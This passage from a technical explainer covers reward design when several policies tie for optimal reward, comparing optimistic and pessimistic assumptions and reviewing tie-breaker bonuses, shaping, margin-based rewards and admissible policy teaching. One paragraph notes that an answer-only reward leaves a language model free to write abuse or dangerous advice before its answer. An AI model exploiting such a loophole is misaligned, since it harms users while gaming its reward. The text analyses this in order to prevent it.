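Without the acyclic condition, an agent could collect the same bonus repeatedly by going in circles. In any task with a time limit, a designer can meet this condition by including the step number in the state, provided the bonus can also depend on the step number. The condition that π* be strictly best for the principal only determines which policy receives the bonus. The proof would work for any deterministic policy in the tie.

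### When the payment isn't available

A principal that assumes ties will break in its favour may have no budget left for the extra ε. In an example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the agent's favourite path earns it 8 and gives the principal 2. Another path earns the agent 7 and gives the principal 3.5. With a budget of 1, the principal can raise the agent's reward on the second path to 8, which creates a tie and uses up the budget. The principal gets 3.5 if the tie breaks in its favour, but if the agent stays on its old path, the principal gets 2, the same as if it had offered no bonus.

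Holding back a small reserve doesn't help, because the principal's utility can jump as the budget changes. With a bonus of 0.99, the second path earns the agent only 7.99, so the agent has no reason to leave its old one. The grid world of Wu and colleagues, which caps extra reward at one unit, has the same defect. The problem matters most when rewards are real payments, such as coupons a navigation app might offer its users. When a designer trains an agent from scratch, rewards are just numbers in a program, so the budget is less likely to be the obstacle.

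A more serious problem is that the designer may be unable to reward the tied policies differently. The lemma lets the principal attach a bonus to any action in any state. The delivery robot's designer can't do this because the doorstep sensor doesn't register the route, so routes A, B and C stay tied however large the bonus is. The all-zero reward has the same problem. A tiny bonus for each intended action would fix it, but only if the designer could already specify and detect the intended action in every state. In such cases, adding even a small bonus requires nearly all the work of reward design.

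Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, found both kinds of obstacle in models where a defender schedules patrols and an attacker who knows the patrol probabilities chooses a target. They call two targets "identical" if the attacker's payoffs from them are equal whatever the defender does. No change to the patrols can steer the attacker from one to the other, so they value a group of identical targets by its worst member. By that rule, the doorstep reward is worth 0.

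Constraints on the patrols can also block the adjustment when the targets aren't identical. In one of their examples, a single patrol has to follow one of four schedules. The optimistic solution mixes three of them equally and assumes the attacker, who is indifferent, will choose the second target, which gives the defender −1/3. But any small change in the mix makes some other target more attractive than the second, and the best payoff the defender can induce nearby is about −2/3. A quite different plan, which mixes the first and fourth schedules almost equally, secures a payoff close to −1/2. So a defender who relies on the optimistic solution overestimates its payoff and also chooses the wrong plan. A reward designer could make the same mistake if changing one weight moved the returns of several tied policies at once.

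A small bonus can't induce a randomised policy either. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, warns that the existence of an optimistic equilibrium "does not by itself justify favorable tie-breaking", and tests whether a favourable reply is "inducible". A reply is inducible if it is the follower's only best reply, or if the leader can make replies arbitrarily close to it uniquely best by changing its commitment slightly. In one example, a risk-averse leader gets 1/2 if the follower mixes its two replies equally and 1/4 if the follower settles on either. The follower is willing to mix only when it is exactly indifferent, and any nudge away from indifference makes one of the two replies uniquely best, so the leader can't induce the 1/2. Likewise, a bonus for one patrol route would make the security robot always take that route instead of tossing a coin.

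### Paying the bonus, and paying enough

Even where a bonus could break the tie, it works only if the designer adds it to the reward. Solving the optimistic problem gives a reward R, but the lemma's guarantee applies to R plus the bonus, so a designer who cites the lemma and then trains on R alone still has the tie. Guo and colleagues describe a similar habit in research on security games, where authors commonly defended the assumption of favourable tie-breaking by saying that a tiny adjustment would induce it. Guo and colleagues worry that defenders who rely on the resulting figures may buy too few patrols, or the wrong kind.

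The bonus also has to be large enough for the agent to notice. Suppose a task has ten decisions, with one state for each, and the designer spends ε = 0.01 in total. The lemma's bonuses add up to 1,023δ, so the first decision carries about 0.005 and the last only about 0.00001. With twenty decisions, the last bonus falls to about 0.00000001. An exact maximiser would respond to that, but a trained agent with noisy estimates probably wouldn't, so the designer would have turned an exact tie into a near-tie. (If every route has the same number of steps, the designer can avoid the doubling and pay 0.001 at each of the ten decisions.)

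A leader can give the follower a noticeable preference and still lose little value. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) measured how much of the optimistic value a leader keeps when its solution must be robust to tie-breaking by an amount ε, in randomly generated games with follower payoffs between −1 and 1. The leader kept essentially all of it for ε up to 0.001, and 97% or 98% at 0.01. At 0.1 it kept between 61% and 79%, depending on the version of the problem, and in a few games no solution existed. In games like these, a leader can break the tie with a small loss if the follower can detect differences of a hundredth, but loses much more if the follower can detect only differences of a tenth.

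## What follows if the designer assumes the worst tied policy?

A designer who expects the worst tied policy ranks reward functions by their pessimistic value. In symbols, the designer solves

maximise over R in 𝓡: [ minimum of U(π) over all π in Π(R) ]

The designer now chooses only the reward, and an imagined opponent then picks the optimal policy the designer likes least. The all-zero reward, which did best when ties were broken in the designer's favor, now does as badly as any reward can. Every policy is optimal under it, so its pessimistic value is the utility of the worst policy in the environment.

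In a small environment, the pessimistic value of a given reward is fairly easy to compute. If the designer's utility, like the return, is linear in the policy's pattern of visits, two linear programs are enough. The first finds the highest possible return, and the second finds the lowest utility among the patterns of visits that reach it. For the doorstep reward, the highest return is 10 and the lowest utility is 0, which comes from route C. Searching over all the rewards the designer could use is harder.

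The calculation also covers only what the designer has written into U. A designer who never thought about the glass door would rate route C as highly as the garden path and compute a pessimistic value of 6.

### A tie worth 1 or 0

A grid world from Wu and colleagues shows how much the assumption can matter. The agent has four steps, just enough to reach either a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2. The designer gains 1 if the agent passes through a certain square on the way to the goal worth 2, and can place extra reward x on that square, up to a budget of 1.

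The agent can't collect the extra reward and then reach the better goal in four steps, so it compares 2 + x with 3.

| Extra reward x | Return through the square | Return avoiding it | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 2.99 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.01 (over budget) | 3.01 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The best achievable value within the budget is 1 under optimism and 0 under pessimism. An optimistic designer spends the whole budget, while a pessimistic one has no reason to prefer any amount, because every amount guarantees 0. Yet x = 1 might bring the designer 1 and can't do worse than x = 0. If the extra reward has no downside for the designer, it makes sense to use the optimistic value as a second criterion when several rewards share the best pessimistic value.

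Wu and colleagues also remove one obstacle from the grid, which opens a second route through the square and a second route that avoids it. The two routes through the square always tie with each other, and so do the two that avoid it, so no choice of x gives the agent a unique best route. But if the budget were slightly above 1, the designer could still guarantee a gain of 1, because both routes through the square would then beat the others. A pessimistic designer can therefore accept ties among optimal policies as long as those ties are harmless.

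### When no best reward exists

The pessimistic problem sometimes has no solution, because the designer's utility can jump at a tie. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (Stein and Zemkoho, 2026) gives a simple example of this in a bilevel problem, where a leader's optimisation contains a follower's. The leader chooses a number x, say between −0.5 and 1, and the follower then chooses y between 0 and 1. The leader wants x + y to be small, and the follower wants xy to be small.

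If x is negative, the follower chooses y = 1, and the leader's cost is x + 1, which is at least 0.5. If x is positive, the follower chooses y = 0, and the cost is x. The leader can therefore bring the cost as close to 0 as it likes by choosing a small enough positive x, but it can never reach 0. At x = 0 the follower is indifferent, so a pessimistic leader must assume y = 1 and a cost of 1. An optimistic leader would choose x = 0 and expect a cost of 0.

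The problem arises only when the best outcome lies at the tie. If the leader could choose any x down to −2, it would choose x = −2, far from the point where the follower is indifferent, and have a loss of −1.

In practice, a leader can choose x = 0.01 and accept a loss of 0.01. But this only replaces the tie with a near-tie, because the follower then prefers y = 0 to y = 1 by just 0.01.

### Solving three nested problems

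The third level that Pujara and Sinha describe is the imagined opponent's problem, which sits between the designer's and the agent's.

Stein and Zemkoho use duality to remove the middle problem. In their setting the leader minimises an objective, so the opponent maximises it. Under suitable conditions, this maximum equals the minimum of a dual problem, whose variables are multipliers on the opponent's constraints, including the constraint that the reply must be optimal for the follower. The leader can then minimise over its own choice and the multipliers together, which leaves a single ordinary optimisation problem.

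The method requires the follower's problem to be convex, the leader's cost to be concave in the follower's reply, and the constraints to be regular enough for duality to hold. Reward design in a small Markov decision process can meet these conditions, because utility and return are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. Training a neural network generally doesn't meet them, because the return is not concave in the network's weights.

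Stein and Zemkoho conclude that pessimistic problems need not be inherently harder than optimistic ones, and report that their method outperformed existing approaches in preliminary experiments. But the reformulation doesn't create a solution where none exists, so their example with x and y still has none. A standard second-order test, which would confirm that a candidate solution is a strict local optimum, also fails at every candidate under their assumptions.

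*Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm intended for larger problems. It keeps two copies of the follower's reply. The first moves toward the follower's best payoff. The second moves toward the reply that is worst for the leader, but is penalized if it gives the follower a lower payoff than the first copy does. Each iteration takes one gradient step for each copy and one for the leader's choice, and the penalty slowly grows. The 2026 version requires the leader's cost to be only concave in the reply, so it allows linear costs, which a 2025 version ruled out by requiring strong concavity.

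On an artificial problem with 1,000 variables and a known solution, the algorithm found the leader's choice in about 1.9 seconds, with a normalised squared error of around 10⁻¹⁰. Two older methods still had errors of about 0.5 when they reached the 400-second time limit.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these figures might suggest. Under several further assumptions, the algorithm approaches a point that satisfies a necessary condition for a local optimum. One assumption is the continuity condition that Pujara and Sinha give for a pessimistic solution to exist. It rules out ties that disappear when the leader changes its commitment slightly, so the guarantee doesn't cover the ties that make pessimistic problems unsolvable. Routes A, B and C meet the condition because they tie however much the designer pays for a parcel, but the tie at x = 1 in the grid world violates it.

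Cao and colleagues also tested the method on spam filtering and inventory planning, but neither test isolates the benefit of pessimism about ties. Spam filters trained with a pessimistic model of the sender were more accurate on average than ordinary filters for every training set. But the ordinary filters did not model an adapting sender, so the gain may come from modelling the sender rather than from pessimism about ties.

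In the inventory test, a model predicts demand, and all production quantities within a set tolerance of the prediction are equally good, so a wider tolerance creates more ties. With a tolerance of 20, the pessimistic method had an average loss of 1,535, against 1,567 for the best rival. With a tolerance of 0, the average losses were 1,566 and 1,706, but there are no ties at that tolerance because the best quantity is unique, so something else in the method must explain that lead.

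### From ties to near-ties

A cautious designer can allow for near-ties by enlarging the set of policies the opponent may choose from:

Π_δ(R) = all policies π with J(π) > J* − δ

Here J* is the highest return under R, and δ is the largest shortfall the designer wants to guard against. The guaranteed value is the minimum of U over this larger set. The leader in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* maximises the same kind of minimum. Increasing δ can lower the guaranteed value of a given reward but never raise it, because the opponent has more policies to choose from.

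Planning for near-ties also ensures that a best reward exists again, at least with finitely many deterministic policies and a closed and bounded set of rewards. Suppose a sequence of rewards converges to R. If a policy's return is less than δ below the best under R, the same is true under every reward far enough along the sequence, because returns change continuously and the inequality is strict. Every policy the opponent can choose at the limit is therefore also available just before it, so the guaranteed value can't suddenly drop at the limit. If the designer plans only for exact ties, the value can drop, because a harmful policy may become optimal only at the limit. In Garrido-Merchán's game, a leader that allows for δ = 0.02 has a best commitment, p = 0.49.

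A guarantee that covers only deterministic policies may miss occasional disasters, because reinforcement learning often produces randomised policies. Suppose the designer gives route A a return of 10 and route C a return of 9, and sets δ to 0.1. A robot that always takes route C falls outside the set, but one that takes route C on one delivery in twenty and route A on the others has a return of 9.95, which is inside it. If broken glass has a utility of 0, this second robot is worth 9.5 to the designer. If broken glass has a utility of −1,000, the robot is worth −40.5.

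### Making every near-optimal policy acceptable

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, apply worst-case planning directly to reward functions. Their designer starts with an existing reward R̄ and a list of forbidden actions in each state. A policy is admissible if it never takes a forbidden action in a state it actually visits. The designer wants to change R̄ as little as possible while making every near-optimal policy admissible:

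minimise over R: [ maximum over π in Π_ε(R) of ‖R̄ − R‖ − λρ(π) ]

subject to: every π in Π_ε(R) is admissible

The first term is the Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards. The score ρ(π) is the policy's return under the original reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, and λ sets how much weight the designer gives this score. Π_ε(R) contains the deterministic policies whose score under the new reward is within ε of the best. The constraint excludes forbidden behaviour, and the maximum means the designer plans for the lowest original score among the policies that remain. Banihashem and colleagues prove that a best reward exists if at least one policy is admissible.

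To see how the solution works, suppose a robot makes a single choice, earning 10 for crossing the flower bed or 8 for taking the path. The designer forbids the flower bed and ε is 1, so the path has to end up ahead by 1, and the gap between the two rewards must change by 3. The smallest change lowers the flower bed to 8.5 and raises the path to 9.5. Its size is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12, compared with 3 for changing only one of the rewards. If both routes had started at 10, breaking the tie by the same margin would have required a change of only about 0.71.

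The designer needs a larger difference in reward to exclude mistakes in rarely visited states from the near-optimal set, because those mistakes hardly affect the overall score. When actions don't affect which states the agent visits, the required difference is ε/μ(s), where μ(s) is the discounted frequency of visits to state s. For example, if ε = 0.1 and a state accounts for 1% of visits, the required difference is 10.

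In this special case, where actions have no effect on later states, the designer can treat each state separately and find the best reward efficiently. In general, the problem is NP-hard even when λ is 0 and the designer cares only about the size of the change. It is also NP-hard to guarantee a solution whose objective value is within a factor of √((|S|·|A|)^(1−p)) of the lowest possible, for any constant p between 0 and 1. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The problem is hard because the designer must choose among admissible policies, and there may be exponentially many of them. Once the designer has picked one policy to enforce, an efficient approximation exists.

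Banihashem and colleagues therefore study a simpler problem, in which the designer picks one admissible policy and makes every policy that behaves differently worse by at least ε. The solution satisfies the original constraint. Its objective value is at most (ε/μ_min)·√(|S|·|A|) above the optimum, where μ_min is the smallest positive visit frequency under any deterministic policy.

They also bound the total price of this solution, Φ, which is the size of the reward change plus λ times the loss in original score:

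(λ + (1 − γ)/2)·Δ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/μ_min)·Δ + (ε/μ_min)·√(|S|·|A|)

Δ is the difference in original score between the best policy overall and the best admissible one. If an admissible policy and a forbidden one tie for the highest original score, Δ is 0 and only the last term remains. That term limits how much the designer can lose by turning the harmful tie into a detectable preference for the admissible policy.

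The bounds can be very loose. With 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1, ε = 0.1, μ_min = 0.05 and Δ = 1, they place the price between 1.05 and 41. (A second pair of bounds measures the gap by the loss from single admissible actions instead of whole policies, which replaces the factor 1/μ_min in the first term with √|S|.)

Banihashem and colleagues tested a local search that starts from the best admissible policy and looks for one that is easier to enforce. In one environment, three goals give rewards of 50, 10 and 5, and the designer forbids the action that leads to the first. The search led the agent to the goal worth 5 because that was easier to enforce than the goal worth 10. Its objective was 3.82, against 14.96 for enforcing the best admissible policy (lower is better). In a second environment, where the designer wanted to keep the agent off the grass, the figures were 7.92 and 9.46.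 In a third, with a cliff, both methods chose the same policy. Requiring a safe margin can thus change which behaviour is worth aiming for. The algorithm works only in environments small enough to list every state in a table.

### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Economists draw a similar distinction in mechanism design, which studies how to write rules, such as those of an auction or a vote, that lead self-interested participants to a desired outcome. Rules partially implement an outcome if at least one equilibrium produces it. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to produce an acceptable outcome.

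Suppose two inspectors examine the same bridge, and each earns 10 if their reports agree and nothing otherwise. If each expects the other to report honestly, each earns 10 by doing the same, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. But always writing "safe" is also an equilibrium, because it also earns them 10 each. The payment rule therefore implements honest reporting partially but not fully.

The doorstep reward does the same for careful delivery, because taking the garden path is one of its optimal policies. The constraint Banihashem and colleagues use is a form of full implementation for a single agent, extended to near-optimal policies.

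The comparison is imperfect because bad equilibria and harmful ties have different causes. An inspector who expects the other to write "safe" would lose 10 by reporting a crack, so a one-cent bonus for honesty wouldn't change the report. A single agent that faces an exact tie loses nothing by switching, so a tiny bonus is enough if the designer can attach it to the right policy. Full implementation can also be impossible. Eric Maskin's *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, which circulated from 1977, proved that a goal must meet a certain condition to be fully implemented, and that some goals don't meet it. The designer in the grid world faces a simpler version of this problem, since a budget of 1 can make the desired route optimal but can't rule out other kinds of optimal route.

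### Is the protection worth its price?

The usual objection to pessimism is that it guards against an adversary that doesn't exist, because the delivery robot gains nothing by breaking glass. If training would have produced route A anyway, a designer who chose the monitored route gets 7 instead of 10 with no added protection.

The objection is stronger when very many policies tie for the highest reward. A language model rewarded only for its final answer can write anything before that answer, including abuse or dangerous advice, and still earn the full reward. Almost every answer-only reward therefore has a very low worst-case value, even if training would never produce the worst text. A designer who always assumes the worst tied policy would have to reject all such rewards, or would have no way to choose between them.

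Stein and Zemkoho describe both assumptions as extreme and mention models of partial cooperation, which use a weighted average of the optimistic and pessimistic values. With weight α on the optimistic value, the doorstep reward is worth 10α and is better than the monitored route when α is above 0.7. But α is a probability only if the agent always takes either the best or the worst policy, and the designer still needs a reason to choose a particular α.

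A designer can plan for the worst without suspecting hostility. Not knowing how training selects a policy is reason enough if the possible loss is large. A designer might reasonably believe that the probability of route C is below one in eight, which is enough to favour the doorstep reward on average if broken glass has a utility of 0. If broken glass has a utility of −1,000, the probability has to be below about one in a thousand. To be 95% confident of this from experience alone, the designer would need about 3,000 independent training runs that never produced route C. Thousands of deliveries by one trained robot wouldn't be enough, because a single training run may settle the route for all of them.

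This reply is much weaker if the designer can inspect the robot before using it. Anyone who watches a few test deliveries and sees the robot heading for the glass can stop it and train again, so the worst tied policy wastes only one training run. Planning for the worst is easier to justify when the harm is severe and the designer can't tell the tied policies apart before the harm happens.

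## Can the designer change the reward so that the tie does no harm?

A designer who finds a harmful tie can often change the reward instead of relying on the tie to break well. Some changes make the bad policies suboptimal. Others leave a tie but ensure that every tied policy is acceptable. Either way, the reward has to depend, directly or indirectly, on whatever makes the bad policies bad.

### Tie-breaker rewards

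The simplest fix is a tie-breaker, a small extra reward that makes one of several tied policies strictly best. Suppose a language model earns 1 for a correct answer in any format, but another program has to read the output. A bonus of 0.05 for the right format makes correct answers in that format earn more than other correct answers. A designer who wants short reasoning can instead subtract a little for each word.

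Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change is enough to break an exact tie between two actions, if the designer can set the reward for every action in every state. The proof works backwards. Write Q(s, a) for the highest return the agent can collect after taking action a in state s. Xu raises Q for the preferred action by ε/(1 + γ), leaves every other value alone, and solves for the reward that produces these values:

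R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (average over next states s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′))

In a finite environment, the designer can solve this by adding a bonus of ε/(1 + γ) for the preferred action and subtracting γ times that bonus from the reward for any move that is certain to lead to the state where the agent can receive it. No reward changes by more than ε. Without the deduction, the agent might go out of its way to reach that state. Ben-Porat and colleagues address such detours with doubling bonuses, which are larger for earlier decisions.

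In practice, the tie-breaker has to be large enough for training to detect and small enough not to override the main reward. Xu reviews an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck in which the prompt asks for reasoning of a certain length, measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models write in). The reward was

1[correct] − 0.0003 · |requested length − actual length|

The length penalty acts as a tie-breaker when an answer is close to the requested length, but it competes with correctness when the answer is far from it. Missing the length by 100 tokens reduces the reward by 0.03, which is small next to the 1 for a correct answer. But if a model could raise its chance of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.8 by running 1,000 tokens over, it would lose 0.3 to gain 0.2. A correct answer that misses the length by more than about 3,333 tokens receives less reward than a wrong answer of exactly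 the right length.

The trained models learned to keep to the requested length. They were more accurate than both a baseline that enforced length with a hard cut-off and the model they started from, and they used fewer tokens than the starting model. These comparisons don't isolate any accuracy lost because of the penalty, since the models compared also differed in other ways.

A tie-breaker improves the pessimistic value only if the designer likes the policy it favours. A plain length penalty favours the shortest correct response, which may be an answer with no reasoning. If the designer wanted short reasoning that could still be checked, the penalty turns a bad response from one of several optimal ones into the only one.

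When several unwanted actions tie with the preferred one, the designer can spread the change in reward across all of them. Banihashem and colleagues give the smallest such change, by Euclidean size, for tasks in which actions don't affect later states. To put the preferred action's reward m above those of k unwanted actions, their formula lowers each unwanted reward by m/(k + 1) and raises the preferred one by km/(k + 1). With nine unwanted actions, each unwanted reward falls by m/10 and the preferred one rises by 9m/10. The size of the change is m√(k/(k + 1)), which is less than m however many actions tie.

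### Why shaping rewards leave ties alone

Designers also add rewards to speed up learning, for example by giving a robot some reward for getting closer to its goal. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, does this without changing the set of optimal policies, so it can't break a tie among them.

The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

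γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, the agent gains each state's potential on entering it and loses the same discounted amount on leaving. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so policies that tied before still tie.

For example, let the garden path be a single square with potential 5, give every other square potential 0, and set γ to 0.9. The delivery robot gains 4.5 when it steps onto the path. One step later it loses 5, which the discount reduces to 4.5. The gain and loss cancel, so Route A is still no better than the route through the glass. An ordinary bonus for using the path would break the tie because the robot would keep the bonus.

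Shaping can still affect which of the tied policies training finds first, because it changes the rewards the agent receives while learning. But the guarantee covers only the set of optimal policies, so the designer can't use it to predict which policy that will be.

### Moving the reward away from the tie

When a leader's best commitment leaves the follower with a tie, the usual advice is to change the commitment slightly, but that advice doesn't specify in which direction or by how much. Wu and colleagues turn the advice into a procedure for a designer who can add rewards at certain states of an existing task. In their motivating example, an attacker plans a route through a computer network, and a defender sets up decoy machines and decides how valuable each will look.

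The defender chooses a list x of extra rewards, one for each decoy. None can be negative, and their total can't exceed a budget C. In the main version of the model, the defender's utility is 1 if the attacker reaches a decoy and 0 otherwise.

Each policy has a region, the set of all x for which that policy is optimal for the attacker. The optimality conditions are linear in x, so each region has flat sides. Two policies tie where their regions meet. A point x in the interior of a region has a positive margin c, meaning that the policy stays optimal after any change to x whose components have absolute values that sum to at most c.

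In the grid world where a bonus of 1 makes two routes tie, the route the designer wants is optimal in the region x ≥ 1, where x is the bonus. A budget of 1 reaches only the boundary of this region, where the routes tie, but a budget of 1.5 lets the designer choose x = 1.5, which has a margin of 0.5.

Wu and colleagues prove that if x lies inside the region of a policy π that gives the designer the best achievable value, the optimistic and pessimistic values of x are equal. Suppose another policy π′ is also optimal at x but worse for the designer, which means it visits the rewarded states less often. If the designer lowers every extra reward by a tiny amount t, the return of π falls by t · U(π) and the return of π′ falls by the smaller amount t · U(π′). The two returns were equal before the change, so π′ now has the higher return. But π should still be optimal after such a small change, because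 x is inside its region. This contradiction shows that π′ can't exist, so every optimal policy at x is equally good for the designer.

The designer can keep ties from doing harm without making the optimal policy unique. In the grid world with one obstacle removed, an interior reward keeps the harmless tie between the two routes through the desired square.

The margin also means that the designer still gets the best value if the agent misjudges the extra rewards, as long as its errors add up to less than c. This guarantee doesn't cover errors in the rest of the reward function.

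### When a margin exists

A suitable interior reward exists exactly when the designer can reach the best optimistic value without using the whole budget. The previous argument in reverse shows why leftover budget helps. If the designer starts with a reward that reaches this value with budget left over, and raises every extra reward by a tiny amount t, each policy π gains t · U(π). The tied policies that are best for the designer then earn more than the other tied policies. If t is small enough, policies that already earned less than the tied ones still do.

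Wu and colleagues also prove that if some permitted reward achieves the best value however the agent breaks ties, then an interior reward does too. The first reward may still lie on a boundary. In one of their examples, one route earns 2 + x₁ and another earns 3 + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are bonuses on two different squares. The routes tie when x₁ = x₂ + 1, but this doesn't matter to the designer because both pass through a rewarded square.

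Wu and colleagues find the interior reward with the largest margin by using a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They first solve the optimistic problem to find the best value. Yes-or-no variables record, for each state and action, whether the policy never takes that action there or the action is among the best available.

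They then fix the designer's value at that level and maximise the margin c, the amount by which the designer can raise or lower any single extra reward while the same policy stays optimal. The set of rewards for which a policy is optimal is convex, so a policy that passes these checks is also optimal for every smaller or mixed change. With two decoys, the program needs only four checks. Without such a method, the designer might have to examine every deterministic policy, and a grid with 36 squares and four actions has 4³⁶ of them, or about 5 × 10²¹.

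The search took 10 to 20 steps. On a laptop, each step took between 0.2 seconds and nearly six minutes on a six-by-six grid. The search is practical for a small planning problem, but it requires a complete list of states and transition probabilities, which a designer training a language model doesn't have.

### How much the margin protects

Wu and colleagues compared the largest-margin reward with an ordinary optimistic solution in three simulated tasks. The attacker earned a reward of 1 for reaching a real target, and the defender had a budget of 4 for decoys. In the two grid tasks, the attacker moved in its intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped sideways.

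Both rewards had the same optimistic value in each task. To estimate the pessimistic value, the researchers found the defender's lowest payoff among all attacker policies whose return was within ε of the best, and then made ε smaller. (Solving for exact ties can fail because computers round numbers.)

| Task | Best value | Ordinary solution, ε = 0.001 | Ordinary solution, ε near 0 | Interior solution, ε = 0.001 | Interior solution, ε near 0 |
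|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-by-six grid | 0.433 | 0.107 | 0.398 | 0.379 | 0.433 |
| Ten-by-ten grid | 0.495 | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.495 |
| Attack graph | 0.655 | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.654 | 0.655 |

The effect is largest in the attack graph, a model of an intruder's steps through a network. An unlucky tie-break there reduces the ordinary solution's value by 62%, while the interior solution loses nothing. The ten-by-ten grid shows no clear difference, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary solution there may also be an interior one.

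In the six-by-six grid, the ordinary solution loses only about 8% of its value when the attacker can choose only among exactly tied policies. If the attacker can also choose policies that fall short of the best by up to 0.001, the loss rises to 75%, so a designer who checked only for exact ties would miss most of the danger. The interior solution loses about 12% at the same tolerance.

The interior solution used more of the budget in every task. In the attack graph, the ordinary solution put 1.218 on one decoy and nothing on the other, while the interior solution put 2.667 and 1.333 on them, which used the whole budget. The model limits only the total, so the defender loses nothing by using all of it, but the defender would pay more if each unit of reward were a real payment.

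The researchers also tested an attacker that makes random mistakes, with costly ones less likely. A temperature parameter, τ, sets how random it is. At τ = 0.01 in the six-by-six grid, the interior solution earned the defender 0.429 and the ordinary solution earned 0.335. In the attack graph, they earned 0.655 and 0.446. The ordinary solution can therefore lose much of its value even against an attacker that, like this one, doesn't break ties against the defender.

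The protection ends when mistakes become large. At τ = 0.1 in the ten-by-ten grid, the defender earned about 0.001 with the interior solution, but could have earned 0.194 by choosing different decoys if it had known τ.

Wu and colleagues also give a lower bound on the value of an interior reward when the agent makes such mistakes:

value ≥ (1 − 2τ · ln|A| / (b(1 − γ))) · best value

Here |A| is the number of actions and b is the gap in return between an optimal policy and the best suboptimal deterministic policy. With four actions, γ = 0.95 and b = 0.1, the bound guarantees 94% of the best value at τ = 0.0001 but only 45% at τ = 0.001. The guarantee weakens as b shrinks because the agent makes more mistakes when another policy is nearly optimal.

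### When the margin measures the wrong thing

The proof that interior rewards are safe requires the designer's utility to depend on the same states that carry the extra reward. Wu and colleagues give an example where the utility depends on a different state. The designer gains 1 if the agent passes through a certain square, but can place a reward only at a goal further on. The agent has two equally good routes to the goal, and one avoids the square.

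A reward of 0.5 at the goal lies well inside the regions of both routes, so small changes to it don't matter, but its optimistic value is 1 and its pessimistic value is 0. The doorstep reward has the same fault. It has a large margin against errors in the price of a parcel, but that margin doesn't rule out the route through the glass.

Wu and colleagues restore the guarantee by measuring the margin over the rewards for every action in every state. A reward with such a margin has exactly one optimal pattern of visits, so no harmful tie can remain, whatever the designer's utility. But a designer who can adjust only a few rewards may be unable to create such a reward, and Wu and colleagues leave open the question of when one exists.

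A result from Xu gives a rough estimate of this broader margin. If no reward changes by more than δ, then no value Q(s, a) changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). So if the intended action's Q-value leads every alternative's by at least g in every state, the action stays optimal as long as δ is below g(1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.99 and a lead of 0.1, the reward can be wrong by up to 0.0005 per step. In a long task, a lead that looks comfortable may therefore protect against only tiny errors if they recur at every step.

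### Leaving only acceptable ties

A designer who can't steer the agent to one policy may still be able to choose a reward whose optimal policies are all acceptable. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2022) does this for tasks in which the agent should reach a goal and avoid obstacles. It sorts states into obstacles, background states and goals, and an episode effectively ends at an obstacle or a goal.

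They say that one policy dominates another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, with a strict difference somewhere. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. Any policy that maximises the reward is Pareto-optimal if

r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the return from wandering through background states forever. Under this condition, hitting an obstacle is worse than wandering, and reaching a goal is better. The condition doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the designer can use the same rewards in different environments.

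Ranking the rewards correctly isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues consider a grid with lava, where γ is 0.9 and one reward function gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for background and 0 for the goal. Wandering forever is then worth −9, so ending quickly in the lava can be better than a long walk to the goal. Of 1,000 random reward functions that ranked lava below background and background below the goal, 90.5% produced a dominated policy.

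These ties are harmless only to a designer who has no preference among Pareto-optimal policies. Suppose one policy has a 5% higher chance of reaching the goal than another, but also an 8% higher chance of hitting lava. Neither dominates the other, so the guarantee allows both. A designer who cares strongly about avoiding lava could still face a harmful tie. The designer must also be able to recognise the obstacles.

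### When a reward can't single out the acceptable policies

A designer may want to let the agent choose freely among several acceptable policies and rule out all others. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can be impossible even with two states and two actions. In the paper's example, the acceptable policies take different actions in the two states, a pattern known as XOR ("exclusive or").

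For instance, suppose a robot puts one sandwich, either egg or cheese, in each of two lunchboxes. The designer wants one egg and one cheese, in either order. The reward for each sandwich depends on its type and its box, but not on what went into the other box. Let a be the extra reward for egg over cheese in the first box, and b the same difference in the second box.

- For egg then cheese to be optimal, it must earn at least as much as two cheese sandwiches, so a ≥ 0, and at least as much as two egg sandwiches, so b ≤ 0.
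- For cheese then egg to be optimal, the same comparisons require a ≤ 0 and b ≥ 0.

Both orders are optimal only if a and b are zero, in which case all four combinations tie. Abel and colleagues prove that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor doesn't help.

A designer who only wants to prevent harm can reward egg in the first box and cheese in the second, which makes one acceptable policy uniquely optimal. This reduces flexibility, which matters if, for example, the kitchen runs out of egg before the first box. The designer can also include the contents of the first box in the state, so that the reward for the second sandwich can depend on the first.

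In a second case from Abel and colleagues, every policy is acceptable except one. Suppose the designer accepts any pair with at least one egg sandwich. No reward makes exactly those three combinations optimal, but a reward of 1 per egg sandwich gives two egg sandwiches a total of 2, each of the two mixed combinations 1, and two cheese sandwiches 0. A robot that maximises this reward makes two egg sandwiches, which is acceptable. The designer only needs every optimal policy to be acceptable, so it doesn't matter that the mixed combinations aren't optimal.

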